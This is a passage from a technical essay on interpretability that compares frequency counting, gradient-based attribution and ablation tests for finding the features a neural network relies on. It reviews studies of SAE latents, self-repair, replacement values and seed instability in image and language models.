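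Frequent input features are often good ones to remove when a network has learned the obvious correlations in its data, but auditors usually want to know about networks that have not. Sahoo and Mishra address this by planting a shortcut. Before training a new network, they added an artificial feature to 95% of one class and 5% of everything else. GRAFT ranked the planted feature among the top three for its class in all 11 tests and first in nine.

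But a feature that is present in 95% of a class would also be near the top of a frequency list, and the researchers acknowledge that both methods would find it. The experiment shows that GRAFT can detect a shortcut, but not that counting would miss it. A stronger test would add the feature to training examples at random, so that the network learns to ignore it, and then tie it to one class in the data used for the explanation. Counting would still rank the feature highly, but attribution should not, because the network doesn't use it.

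### Features inside the network

For internal features, the covariance formula from Guo and colleagues shows what information is missing from activations:

$$\mathbb{E}[z\,g] = \mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[g] + \mathrm{cov}(z, g)$$

where $g$ is again the gradient. Class frequency enters through the average activation $\mathbb{E}[z]$. The covariance is large when the network is most sensitive to a latent on the same inputs that activate it.

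Suppose a latent has the same activation and the same gradient whenever it is active, and its gradient is zero otherwise. If it is active with frequency $f$, the covariance between activation and gradient is $(1-f)/f$ times the product of their averages. At a frequency of 90%, the covariance is a ninth of that product. At 10%, it is nine times the product, so multiplying average activation by average gradient would give only a tenth of the true average of activation times gradient. Multiplying the averages is therefore more accurate for features that are common within a class, but it still requires the gradient, which frequency counts don't provide.

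Guo and colleagues prove that activations and outputs alone can't determine the effect of ablating a latent. Suppose two latents, for comb and wattle, always have equal activations on hen photographs. One network computes its hen score from the comb latent, and another computes the same score from the wattle latent. The two networks have the same activations and outputs on every photograph, but ablating the comb latent removes the first network's score and leaves the second's unchanged. The proof covers any ablation or other edit that moves activations in a direction in which they never vary across the observed inputs. Frequency, correlation and differences between class averages share this limit, while gradients avoid it because they are computed through the network's later layers.

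They then tested whether this matters for selection, using four language models and tasks such as naming a country's capital. They added each candidate latent's direction to the activations, measured the effect, and checked which methods ranked the latent with the largest effect first in its group. Attribution did so in 16 of 28 cases, the dependence-based method that had proposed the candidates in 3, and regression coefficients in 1.

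In a second test, they used each method to choose up to ten latents per task and ablated the sets on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients in every combination of model and task. The advantage remained when they divided each effect by the size of the change to the activations, to account for some sets disturbing the layer more. Attribution also beat selection by differences between class averages in most cases. That method is the closest of these to counting, because if a latent has the same strength whenever it is active, the difference between its class averages is proportional to the difference in how often it is active in each class.

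The test's design favours attribution, because attribution estimates the same kind of effect that the researchers then measured. The test shows that observational scores are a poor way to find latents with large ablation effects, but it doesn't establish whether attribution gives a better explanation.

A larger experiment had a similar result for neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) look for groups of neurons that the language model Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly uses together. For each prompt, they select the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer, then search for groups of neurons that are often selected together. They count a group as explaining a prompt if removing it clearly changes the model's prediction of the next word, and if keeping it while removing most other neurons in the same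 layers largely preserves that prediction. They repeat the procedure with different scoring methods and test the groups on about 850,000 prompts.

| Score for choosing neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation | 2.72% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

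Every score that used activation without a gradient did slightly worse than the shuffled groups. This baseline is stronger than it sounds, because Shilov and colleagues built it by exchanging neurons between groups that activation times gradient had already found, so the shuffled groups still contained well-chosen neurons.

The choice of output to attribute also mattered. The gradient of the model's top prediction gave 9.94%, compared with 8.88% for the gradient of the word that actually came next in the text. This supports counting over images grouped by predicted label.

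These scores measure how active a neuron is on one prompt, so its frequency over many prompts could still be more informative. The same neurons are often very active on every prompt, and correcting for shared features might remove some of them.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from image classifiers in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. Their method, CODEC, uses integrated gradients to compute how much each channel contributes to the network's top class. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on those contributions to find modes, which are groups of channels that tend to contribute together. For comparison, they trained the same kind of autoencoder on activations. For each class, they found the most correlated contribution mode and the most correlated activation mode, and removed each mode's strongest channels.

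In ResNet-50, channels picked from contribution modes mattered more than those picked from activation modes. Removing 2% of the channels, picked from the two contribution modes most correlated with black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and largely preserved it on others. When channels were picked from activation modes, more of them had to be removed to stop the network from recognising a class.

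The contrast was sharper in a vision transformer. Toward the last layers, activation modes became increasingly correlated with the classes, and were more correlated with them than the contribution modes were. But in the deeper half of the network, removing channels from a class's activation mode hurt other classes more than the class itself. Melander and colleagues conclude that the most active features increasingly differ from the ones that drive the label, and that some of the most active features may work against it. If so, a frequency list made near the output, where class information is easiest to find, could contain many features that lower the score of the class they are typical of.

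Melander and colleagues built the contribution modes from positive contributions only, which excluded channels that lower the score, but they did not filter the activation modes this way. Part of the gap may therefore come from knowing the sign of each contribution rather than its size. The transformer sample is also small, with six trials per layer, each on ten classes with ten images per class.

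None of these three studies counts how many images of a class activate each feature, so none compares class frequency itself with attribution. An analyst could easily make this comparison by ranking PatchSAE's latents for each class by frequency, by frequency corrected for shared features, and by average activation times gradient. The analyst would then take the same number of latents from the top of each list and compare their necessity and sufficiency rates.

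### Where attribution fails

Attribution scores can also be badly wrong. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tests several ways to choose nodes for a circuit, a set of features across layers that should account for a classification. The basic method ranks each layer's features by a gradient estimate of their effect on the class score. A refinement called edge-based discovery counts only the effect that passes through features already chosen in the next layer. A second refinement corrects the gradients, which are very noisy in vision transformers, by pruning and rescaling some of the paths they travel along.

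The table shows how much of the class score each circuit keeps, averaged over circuit sizes, when everything outside the circuit is replaced with medians over the dataset. The networks are a transformer trained with labels (ViT), one trained without them (DINOv2), and CLIP.

| Features | Selection | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Random | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Neurons | Raw gradients | 23.0% | 25.8% | 29.2% |
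| Neurons | Both refinements | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| SAE latents | Random | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| SAE latents | Raw gradients | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| SAE latents | Edge-based discovery | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| SAE latents | Both refinements | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

For neurons in the first two networks, raw gradients were about as good as choosing at random. Gradient-based selection kept most of the score when it used SAE latents and corrected gradients. These results vary so much that "attribution" is too broad a category to compare with frequency. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* doesn't test selection by frequency or activation, so its results don't show where frequency would rank in the table. Selecting neurons by frequency would beat raw gradients if it did only slightly better than chance.

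The contrast between the best circuits and random sets of latents was much weaker when they were removed than when they were kept. By the same kind of average, removing random sets eliminated 78% to 90% of the score, while removing the best circuits eliminated over 99%. Testing only whether the selected latents are necessary could therefore make a poor selection look adequate.

Sahoo and Mishra saw similar differences between methods in graph networks. For one network on CiteSeer, the features chosen by integrated gradients preserved an accuracy of 0.794, and those chosen by input times gradient preserved 0.364. This gap is more than three times the largest gap between integrated gradients and frequency in their tests.

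Xie and Al-Moubayed make the most detailed case against attribution, in a study of the language model GPT-2 on short film reviews. They trained two small classifiers, one linear and one nonlinear, to predict from SAE latents whether a review was positive. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and activation times gradient (measured from an average baseline) to score each latent's influence on those classifiers. To test causal effects, they changed the latents inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted its preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

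On the nonlinear classifier, the three methods agreed reasonably well, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. They correlated only weakly with the size of the measured effects (0.20 to 0.28 over 116 latents) and slightly negatively with their direction. Most of the associations were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Methods built from the same ingredients can evidently make the same errors, so agreement between two attribution methods isn't a reliable check on either.

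Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared SHAP scores for single sentences with scores averaged over 2,000 sentences. The table gives the average rank correlation with measured ablation effects, first for the linear classifier and then for the nonlinear one.

| Latents compared | Scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | Single sentence | 0.41, 0.35 | 0.14, 0.10 |
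| All candidates | Averaged | −0.27, −0.22 | −0.16, −0.24 |
| Active ones only | Single sentence | 0.20, 0.08 | 0.14, 0.09 |
| Active ones only | Averaged | 0.29, 0.37 | −0.31, −0.44 |

Among the latents active in a given sentence, single-sentence SHAP scores are no better than frequency at ranking latents by the size of their effects, and for the nonlinear classifier they are worse. SHAP scores do much better when inactive latents are included, because many candidates are inactive in any given sentence and ablating an inactive latent has no effect. That advantage comes mostly from identifying which latents are active, which can be read directly from the activations.

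For direction, the single-sentence scores kept their advantage, and the researchers conclude that averaging destroys this information. Their own formula suggests why. For the linear classifier, a latent's score on one sentence is

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is its weight, $x_j$ its activation and $\mu_j$ its average activation over a sample of reviews. Averaged over another large sample of reviews, positive and negative together, the difference in brackets should be close to zero. What is left is mostly sampling noise with an arbitrary sign, and the same arbitrary signs applied to all 100 test sentences can easily correlate in the wrong direction each time.

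A class profile wouldn't cancel in this way. Averaged over hens alone, the bracket becomes the difference between the latent's average activation on hens and its average activation overall. So the finding is a good reason not to average signed scores over a whole dataset. It is a weaker reason to distrust averages within a class, though some cancellation can remain there.

The low agreement with causal effects also needs qualification, because the attribution scores explain the small classifiers, while the ablations measure GPT-2's own word preference. Xie and Al-Moubayed separated the two so that the test would concern the language model, but a latent may be useful to a classifier trained on GPT-2's activations without affecting GPT-2's next word. Guo and colleagues took gradients of the same output they measured, and their estimates predicted the direction of most single ablations. These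 results are compatible, and they suggest that attribution is much less reliable when it is computed on a stand-in for the network than on the network itself.

In a final experiment, the researchers changed a sentence's sentiment with a known edit and tested whether attribution could identify the latents whose activations had changed. SHAP scored 0.79 when they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" and 0.52 when they deleted a sentiment word, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suspect that a deletion changes many latents slightly. Class frequency also misses evidence from absent features, because if a network rejects "duck" partly because it detects no flat bill, there is no active latent to count.

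### Counting attributions instead of activations

An analyst can also score features on each example and then count how often each one scores highly. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced an early version of this method in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* to look for neurons that express a particular fact in the language model BERT. For each fact, they wrote several differently worded prompts and used integrated gradients to score the neurons on each prompt. A neuron passed on a prompt if its score exceeded a set fraction of the highest score, and they kept only the neurons that passed on a large share of the prompts. This should exclude a neuron that responds to one wording, because it would pass on only a few prompts.

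A baseline used plain activations instead of attribution scores and kept the same counting step. Both versions returned about four neurons per fact. With attribution, two facts of different kinds shared 0.09 neurons on average. With activations, they shared 1.92, or about half of each list. Requiring a neuron to be active on most prompts for a fact favoured neurons that are active for nearly any fact.

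Shilov and colleagues also combined attribution with counting, and found that some neurons rank highly too often even when ranked by attribution. They call a neuron "always on" if it is among the highest-scoring in its layer on more than 20% of prompts. They removed 17 such neurons from their groups but left them active when testing whether a group was sufficient. The groups are therefore sufficient only with the help of these neurons, so an account of the whole prediction would have to include them.

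The combination can find groups that single ablations would miss. One such group consists of six neurons in six layers and favours words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". On 100 test prompts, removing all six neurons changed the prediction drastically, while removing any one made almost no difference. One neuron was nearly sufficient by itself, but the other five could replace it.

The same procedure works for a class of images. Let the attribution frequency of a feature be the share of the class's images on which its score exceeds a fraction $\tau$ of the highest score on that image:

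$$q_j = \frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x \in I_c}\mathbf{1}\Big[A_j(x) > \tau \max_i A_i(x)\Big]$$

In the zebra example, the highest contribution on every photograph is 3, so with $\tau = 0.2$ a feature needs a contribution above 0.6 to count.

| Feature | Class frequency | Attribution frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Legs | 100% | 0% |
| Stripes | 90% | 90% |
| Grass | 70% | 0% |
| Crest | 70% | 70% |

Legs and grass drop out without any ablation. A cut-off of 70% selects stripes and crest, the pair that keeps all 100 labels, but a cut-off of 80% excludes the crest again.

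## What an ablation result can and cannot establish

The claim that a network needs certain features rests on ablation, whether an analyst shortlists them by counting activations or attributions. Suppose 30 of 40 hen photographs lose their label when the analyst sets a set of features $S$ to zero. This shows that the label on those 30 photographs depended on $S$ having its usual activations rather than zeros. Other replacement values or other photographs might give a different result. The 10 photographs that kept their label are harder to interpret, because a network can use a feature and still reach the same label without it.

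Most research on these problems has used language models, and far fewer findings come from networks that process images.

### The replacement value

Zero is the most common replacement value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is arbitrary, since nothing guarantees that a component of a language model is at rest when its activation is zero. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads in language models, splits a component's output into its average over a reference set and its variation around that average:

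$$z(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both the average and the deviation from it, $\delta(x)$, while replacement with the average removes only $\delta(x)$. The two ablations therefore measure different effects, and their results can differ without either being wrong.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, accepts zero as the ablation value for units that are zero by default, such as SAE latents. Most latents are inactive on most inputs, so later layers regularly receive activations in which a comb latent is zero. But they may never receive activations in which twenty hen latents are zero and everything else about the hen is still present. Replacing units with their average values can also produce unnatural activations. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which no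 input produces.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacement values on one scale. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single detail. For images, the equivalent would be a photograph of a hen and a matching one of a duck. If a feature's activation is $h$ on the hen and $d$ on the duck, replacing it with $v$ on the hen photograph gives a dose of

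$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - (h + d)}{h - d}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the hen's value in place, −1 replaces it with the duck's value, and 0 replaces it with the midpoint of the two. If a latent has an activation of 3 on the hen and 0 on the duck, zero ablation has a dose of −1, the same as swapping in the duck's value. If the activation on the duck is 1 instead, zero ablation has a dose of −2 and pushes the latent past the duck's value. Zero ablation is therefore harsher on latents that both classes share than on latents that are inactive in the rival class.

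For mean ablation, the dose depends on the reference set. If a share $q$ of that set are hens and the rest are ducks, the average dose is $2q - 1$, which is 0 when there are equal numbers of each. With hens only, it is +1, so the analyst replaces one typical hen value with another and removes almost nothing that separates hens from ducks. The class mean is therefore a poor choice for testing features common to the class.

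Even with a balanced set, mean ablation can give individual pairs extreme doses. If the latent's activation is 3 on one hen and 2.8 on its matching duck, and the overall average is 2, the dose is −9. Ahmad and colleagues measured doses of up to 5.1 in absolute value under mean ablation. Resampling instead takes the value from a randomly chosen input. With a balanced pool, about half the draws come from another hen and change little, and the rest come from ducks. A necessity rate measured this way therefore mixes photographs that lost the feature with photographs that kept it.

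Resampling also disturbs the layer more than mean replacement does. If the replacement is an independent draw from the same distribution, its average squared distance from the original value is twice the variance, while the mean's is equal to the variance. The typical disturbance is therefore $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, which could account for some of the extra damage.

The choice of replacement value seems to affect the size of an ablation's effect more than the ranking of components by importance. *Beyond Importance* (2026) tested groups of components in GPT-2 small on recalling facts. The same group ranked first under zero ablation, mean ablation and swaps with other inputs, but the measured effects differed. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the same three kinds of replacement in a much larger model. Swapping in activations from inputs with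 a different answer did the most damage, because it steers the model towards the wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. A necessity rate of 75% therefore means little unless the analyst states the replacement value, and a careful analyst would report the rate for at least two replacement values.

### Side effects of normalisation

An ablation can also affect the output through the network's normalisation. Transformers repeatedly divide their activations by a factor $S$ that grows with the length of the activation vector. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show that ablating an attention head tends to shorten the vector, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If $S'$ is the factor after ablation, $M$ the original score of the correct answer, and $\Delta D$ the change in what the head itself adds to that score, then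 the score changes by

$$\Delta M = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) M + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

as long as no later component responds in any other way. Suppose the score is 10, the head adds 0.3 to it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Ablating the head then lowers the score by only about 0.11, because the rescaling adds 0.2 to it.

For one head in a small language model, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens on which it contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed at its original value.

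Rescaling every class score by the same factor doesn't change which class scores highest, so normalisation just before the final layer should distort score drops much more than necessity rates. Normalisation in earlier layers can distort both.

### When nothing happens

Ablation relies on an old test from philosophy, which counts an event as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Mueller illustrates the test's best-known weakness with a standard example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it breaks. Because either rock alone would have broken it, neither passes the test. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The hen's comb and beak also both fail the test if either alone is enough for the label.

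In a related case called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. This difference affects where to look for a substitute latent. All the latents in one SAE are computed from the same activations, so ablating the comb latent can't switch on a beak latent in that layer. Any substitute there must already have been active, and only later layers can respond to the ablation. PatchSAE covers the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder, which leaves one later layer where a substitute could switch on.

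Mueller concedes that causes in a network usually add up, so removing one still lowers the score by a measurable amount. Measuring the margin between "hen" and the next class therefore reveals many contributions that counting lost labels misses. The margin measurement fails if the score levels off once either feature is present. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an" come close, since the model still worked with any one of them removed, but not with all six removed.

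Mueller also argues that missing a few causes is a problem, because if networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will miss the same kinds every time. A similar bias could occur within a class. The clearest hen photographs probably contain the most evidence for the label, so they may be the last to lose it, and a necessity rate would then mainly reflect the photographs with little other evidence. In the zebra example, ablating stripes changed only the labels of animals without an active crest feature.

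### Self-repair in later layers

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that later layers can make up for much of an ablation. While a language model with 7 billion parameters completed 1,209 factual statements, they replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. For each layer, they compared the direct effect, what the layer itself adds to the answer's score, with the total effect, which also includes how later layers respond to the ablation.

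McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as its direct effect, because an ablation can also break later computations. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. When a middle layer was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer and now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding from a weak ablation effect that a component is unimportant.

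Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups come from training with dropout, but the model in this study had been trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda extended the finding to single attention heads, ordinary text and several families of language models. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that the output keeps when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to normalisation and some of the rest to small sets of neurons that differ between prompts. They doubt that there is a single explanation.

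Ahmad and colleagues argue that one does. In each of their four models, one or two core neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. They changed the core in steps and measured the contribution $E_r$ of individual later neurons and directions, each labelled $r$. For 68 of the 81 they tested, the contribution followed a straight line within the range of natural activations:

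$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ was negative for 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. A counterweight opposes the core in the intact model and opposes it less as the core's signal weakens. Suppose a core neuron adds 5 to a score and a counterweight responds by subtracting 2. Removing the core neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3. An analyst who expected a fall of 5 might infer that a backup had compensated for the loss, when the counterweight had only stopped subtracting.

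If this account is right, the ablation correctly measured the core's net effect, and the mistake is to treat that effect as the core's own contribution. Most of the evidence comes from a single true-or-false task. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the later neurons and directions because these promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They acknowledge that other components might become active only after an ablation.

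*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports compensation in an image network after whole blocks of layers were ablated. The control used random changes of the same size at the same positions. The compensation depended on what the missing block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance, so it is unlikely to be only a reaction to unusual activations.

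### Removing the main features to find their backups

Ablating a whole shortlist reveals features that can replace one another within the list, but it misses replacements outside the list. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for these missed replacements in language models by ablating the main components first and then testing what is left.

The main example is a well-studied mechanism in GPT-2 small. The model is given a sentence in which Mary and John went to a store and John gave a drink to someone, and it has to complete the sentence with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified three attention heads that supply the name and eight backup heads. In the intact model, the correct name leads the other by 2.57. Ablating the three main heads reduces this lead by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the backups reduces it by 1.9 times as much as the separate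 effects would suggest.

For each remaining component $u$, Gong and colleagues measure how much its effect grows once the main set $S$ is gone:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ ablated}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ intact})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output when $u$ is ablated. A backup has a positive score, and a component that works independently of $S$ scores zero even if it is important. The ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when the researchers first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the original three.

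Gong and colleagues also prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing. Counting activations or attributions could not then distinguish the two.

It is less clear whether a backup belongs in the explanation of the original label. A counterweight contributed to that label, but a dormant backup did not, so including a dormant backup would describe the network's robustness rather than how it reached the label. Ahmad and colleagues examined the same mechanism in GPT-2 small and found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed their straight line, all seven as counterweights. At least some of the apparent backups there may have been active before the ablation.

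To apply the method to hens, an analyst could test every other feature once with the hen list intact and once with it ablated. This takes about two runs per candidate for each photograph. With 49,152 latents, the analyst would need to narrow the candidates first. In later layers, the candidates should include latents that are inactive in the intact network.

### Removing a feature versus inserting it

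Removing features misses redundant causes, so Mueller recommends inserting features as well. If raising a comb latent on a photograph of a duck produces the label "hen", the network can use the comb as evidence, even if it doesn't need the comb to recognize any hen. Patching replaces a feature's activation on one input with its activation on another.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that neither test limits what the other can show. The proof assumes that features add their contributions to the margin. Let $\beta_i$ be the weight of feature $i$ in the margin of "hen" over "duck", and $a_i$ its activation. On the duck photograph, the two interventions change the margin by

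$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\,[a_i(\text{hen}) - a_i(\text{duck})], \qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,a_i(\text{duck})$$

Patching depends on the difference between the two photographs, while ablation depends on the level in one of them. An analyst cannot infer either number from the other with certainty.

Khemais's construction needs only two features, each with a weight of 1, an activation of −0.5 on the duck and an activation of 1 on the hen. The margin is their weighted sum, which is −1 for the duck and 2 for the hen, and a positive margin gives the label "hen". Patching either feature from the hen into the duck raises the duck's margin to 0.5, so its label becomes "hen". Ablating either feature changes neither label, because it leaves a margin of −0.5 on the duck and 1 on the hen. Patching a single feature can therefore change a label even when neither label depends on that feature alone.

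Ablating a latent can also change a classification when replacing its value does not. Suppose a latent contributes 2 to the margin on both the hen and duck photographs, and the hen's total margin is 1. Ablating the latent changes the hen's classification to duck, but replacing its value with the duck's changes nothing. Features that two classes share can easily behave this way.

Patching in this sense differs from the test behind the sufficiency rate. It has its own weakness, which is that a duck with a comb may produce activations unlike those of any real photograph. A changed label shows that the network can respond to the comb, but not that it did so when classifying the hens. Khemais found the predicted mismatch in small transformers trained on artificial tasks, where patching one component had more than enough effect to change the answer but ablating it left most answers correct.

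### Damage that is not specific to a class

A high necessity rate for hens could also come from general damage to the network. Matched controls compare the chosen features with others, but an analyst should also compare classes. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* has a good design for this. It ablates the neurons selected for one subject area and measures accuracy in that area and in the others. It also ablates the neurons selected for the other areas and measures accuracy in the first area. In both comparisons, accuracy fell more when the ablated neurons had been selected for the area being tested. This held for every area and every replacement value used.

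For birds, the analyst would ablate the hen list and count how many hens, ducks and teapots lose their labels, then ablate the duck and teapot lists and count how many hens lose theirs. The second step checks whether hens lose their labels after almost any disturbance, in which case a high necessity rate for the hen list would be unremarkable.

A drop in only one class can also mislead. Khemais shows this with a case in which the ablated features account for the whole difference between two inputs, with equal and opposite contributions. Suppose the margin of "hen" over "duck" is 3 on a hen and −1 on a duck, and a set of features contributes 2 on the hen and −2 on the duck. Without the set, both photographs have a margin of 1, and the network labels both "hen". The necessity rate is zero for the hen and 100% for the duck, although the set contributes 2 toward the correct label in each photograph.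 Which class loses its label depends on which one the network favors without the set.

Some general damage from ablation is a side effect of how SAEs represent very large activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) examined ten language models. A few activations were so large that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction. They trained several SAEs on each model, differing only in their random initialization, and ranked the latents by how much ablating each one harmed the model's predictions relative to the unedited SAE. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose ablation did the most harm had no close match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 latents drawn at random.

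This happens because an SAE can represent the dominant direction in many ways. Suppose two latents have the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and each has an activation of 5. Together they produce (8, 0), because their sideways components cancel. Ablating the first leaves (4, −3), which halves the intended value and adds a sideways component. Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each of the 50 latents in four models and reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage, so most of the harm came from breaking this cancellation.

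Such latents could pass both tests in the proposal while revealing little about any class. In one of the Llama models, they were active almost only at the first position of each text, so a count that requires just one active position per text could give them a frequency near 100%. Ablating them does great damage, so they would also appear necessary.

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most damaging latents that recurred in another SAE rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation, like the $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ term in the basic design, did not show the problem. Vision transformers also have background patches with unusually large activations, so image SAEs may be vulnerable, but Delisle and Tan did not test them.

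### Results that depend on the SAE

Even when an SAE has no such artefacts, it leaves out part of the layer. If $h$ is the true activation vector, $\hat{h}$ the SAE's reconstruction, and latent $s$ contributes $z_s d_s$, an analyst can pass on either of two vectors after the ablation:

$$\hat{h} - z_s d_s \qquad \text{or} \qquad h - z_s d_s$$

The first method discards everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so it needs the reconstruction baseline. The second keeps the reconstruction error, so the analyst can compare the result with the original network. But the error may also contain evidence for "hen", in which case the latents will seem less necessary than the information they represent.

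A good overall reconstruction score does not rule this out. In one model, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Necessity also depends on how the SAE was trained. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied latents in language models that respond to just one word or piece of a word, which makes it easy to compare SAEs. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, ablating these latents lowered the model's score for the matching token by a statistically significant amount. But the consequences differed between families of SAEs (sets trained with the same recipe). In one family, the token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, while latents in two other families were harder to replace. The researchers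 suspect the training recipe caused this difference, because the type of activation function didn't explain it.

Two SAEs with the same recipe can disagree as well. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on the image networks DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, changing only the random seed, and matched latents across SAEs by the similarity of their directions. Li then ablated each latent and its match separately and compared the resulting changes, $\delta$ and $\delta'$, in the network's output over a set of images:

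$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random directions.

Two latents can point in the same direction and still fail, because they may be active on different patches. Li's check, which takes less compute, compares what the latents add to the layer. Its error is $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, where $c$ is the cosine between the directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the activation patterns, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With identical directions and equal strength, a $\rho$ of 0.8 gives an error of 0.4. The check correctly predicted the outcome for at least 98.7% of pairs in each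 setting.

The claim that "latent 4,012 is necessary for hens" may not hold for a retrained SAE. Delisle and Tan cite evidence that groups of latents span similar spaces in different SAEs even when single latents don't recur, so results for groups may be more stable. An analyst can check this by repeating the whole procedure with several seeds and reporting how much the necessity rate varies.

A problem remains when an analyst uses a second SAE to trace an ablation's effect on the next layer. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents, using the Pythia language models. In 74% to 89% of cases, ablating one latent changed which latents the next layer's SAE selected. Latents that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change in that SAE's activations.

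The selection rule exaggerates small changes. Suppose an SAE keeps two latents and the top three scores are 5, 3.1 and 3. If an ablation raises the third score to 3.2, that latent's activation jumps from 0 to 3.2 and the second latent's falls from 3.1 to 0, although neither score moved by more than 0.2. Li found that decoding the latents that enter and leave the selection gives a larger change in the model's activations than actually occurs. In an SAE that keeps every positive score, latents whose scores crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change.

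Some of the later latents that seem to depend on the ablated feature may have changed only because they were close to the cut-off. This affects any account of how the feature influenced the label, but not a necessity rate, because the network reaches its label without the second SAE.

### What different results support

The inferences below apply to the replacement values and photographs that the analyst tested and, for latents, to the particular SAE.

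| Result for hen photographs | What the analyst can infer | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one feature removes the label | The label depends on that feature | Measure other classes and repeat with another replacement value |
| Only ablating several features together removes the label | The label depends on the set, but on no single member tested | Measure each member's effect on the margin, alone and after ablating the others |
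| Ablation doesn't remove the label | The network can reach the label without these features, whether or not it used them | Check the margin, look for backups and insert the features into other photographs |
| Ablation doesn't remove the label, but insertion gives it to ducks | The network can treat the feature as evidence for "hen" | Ablate it on hens together with possible substitutes |
| Ablation removes labels in all classes | The network needs the features generally, or the ablation disrupted it | Use a matched control and check for very large activations |

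## From necessary features to an account of a decision

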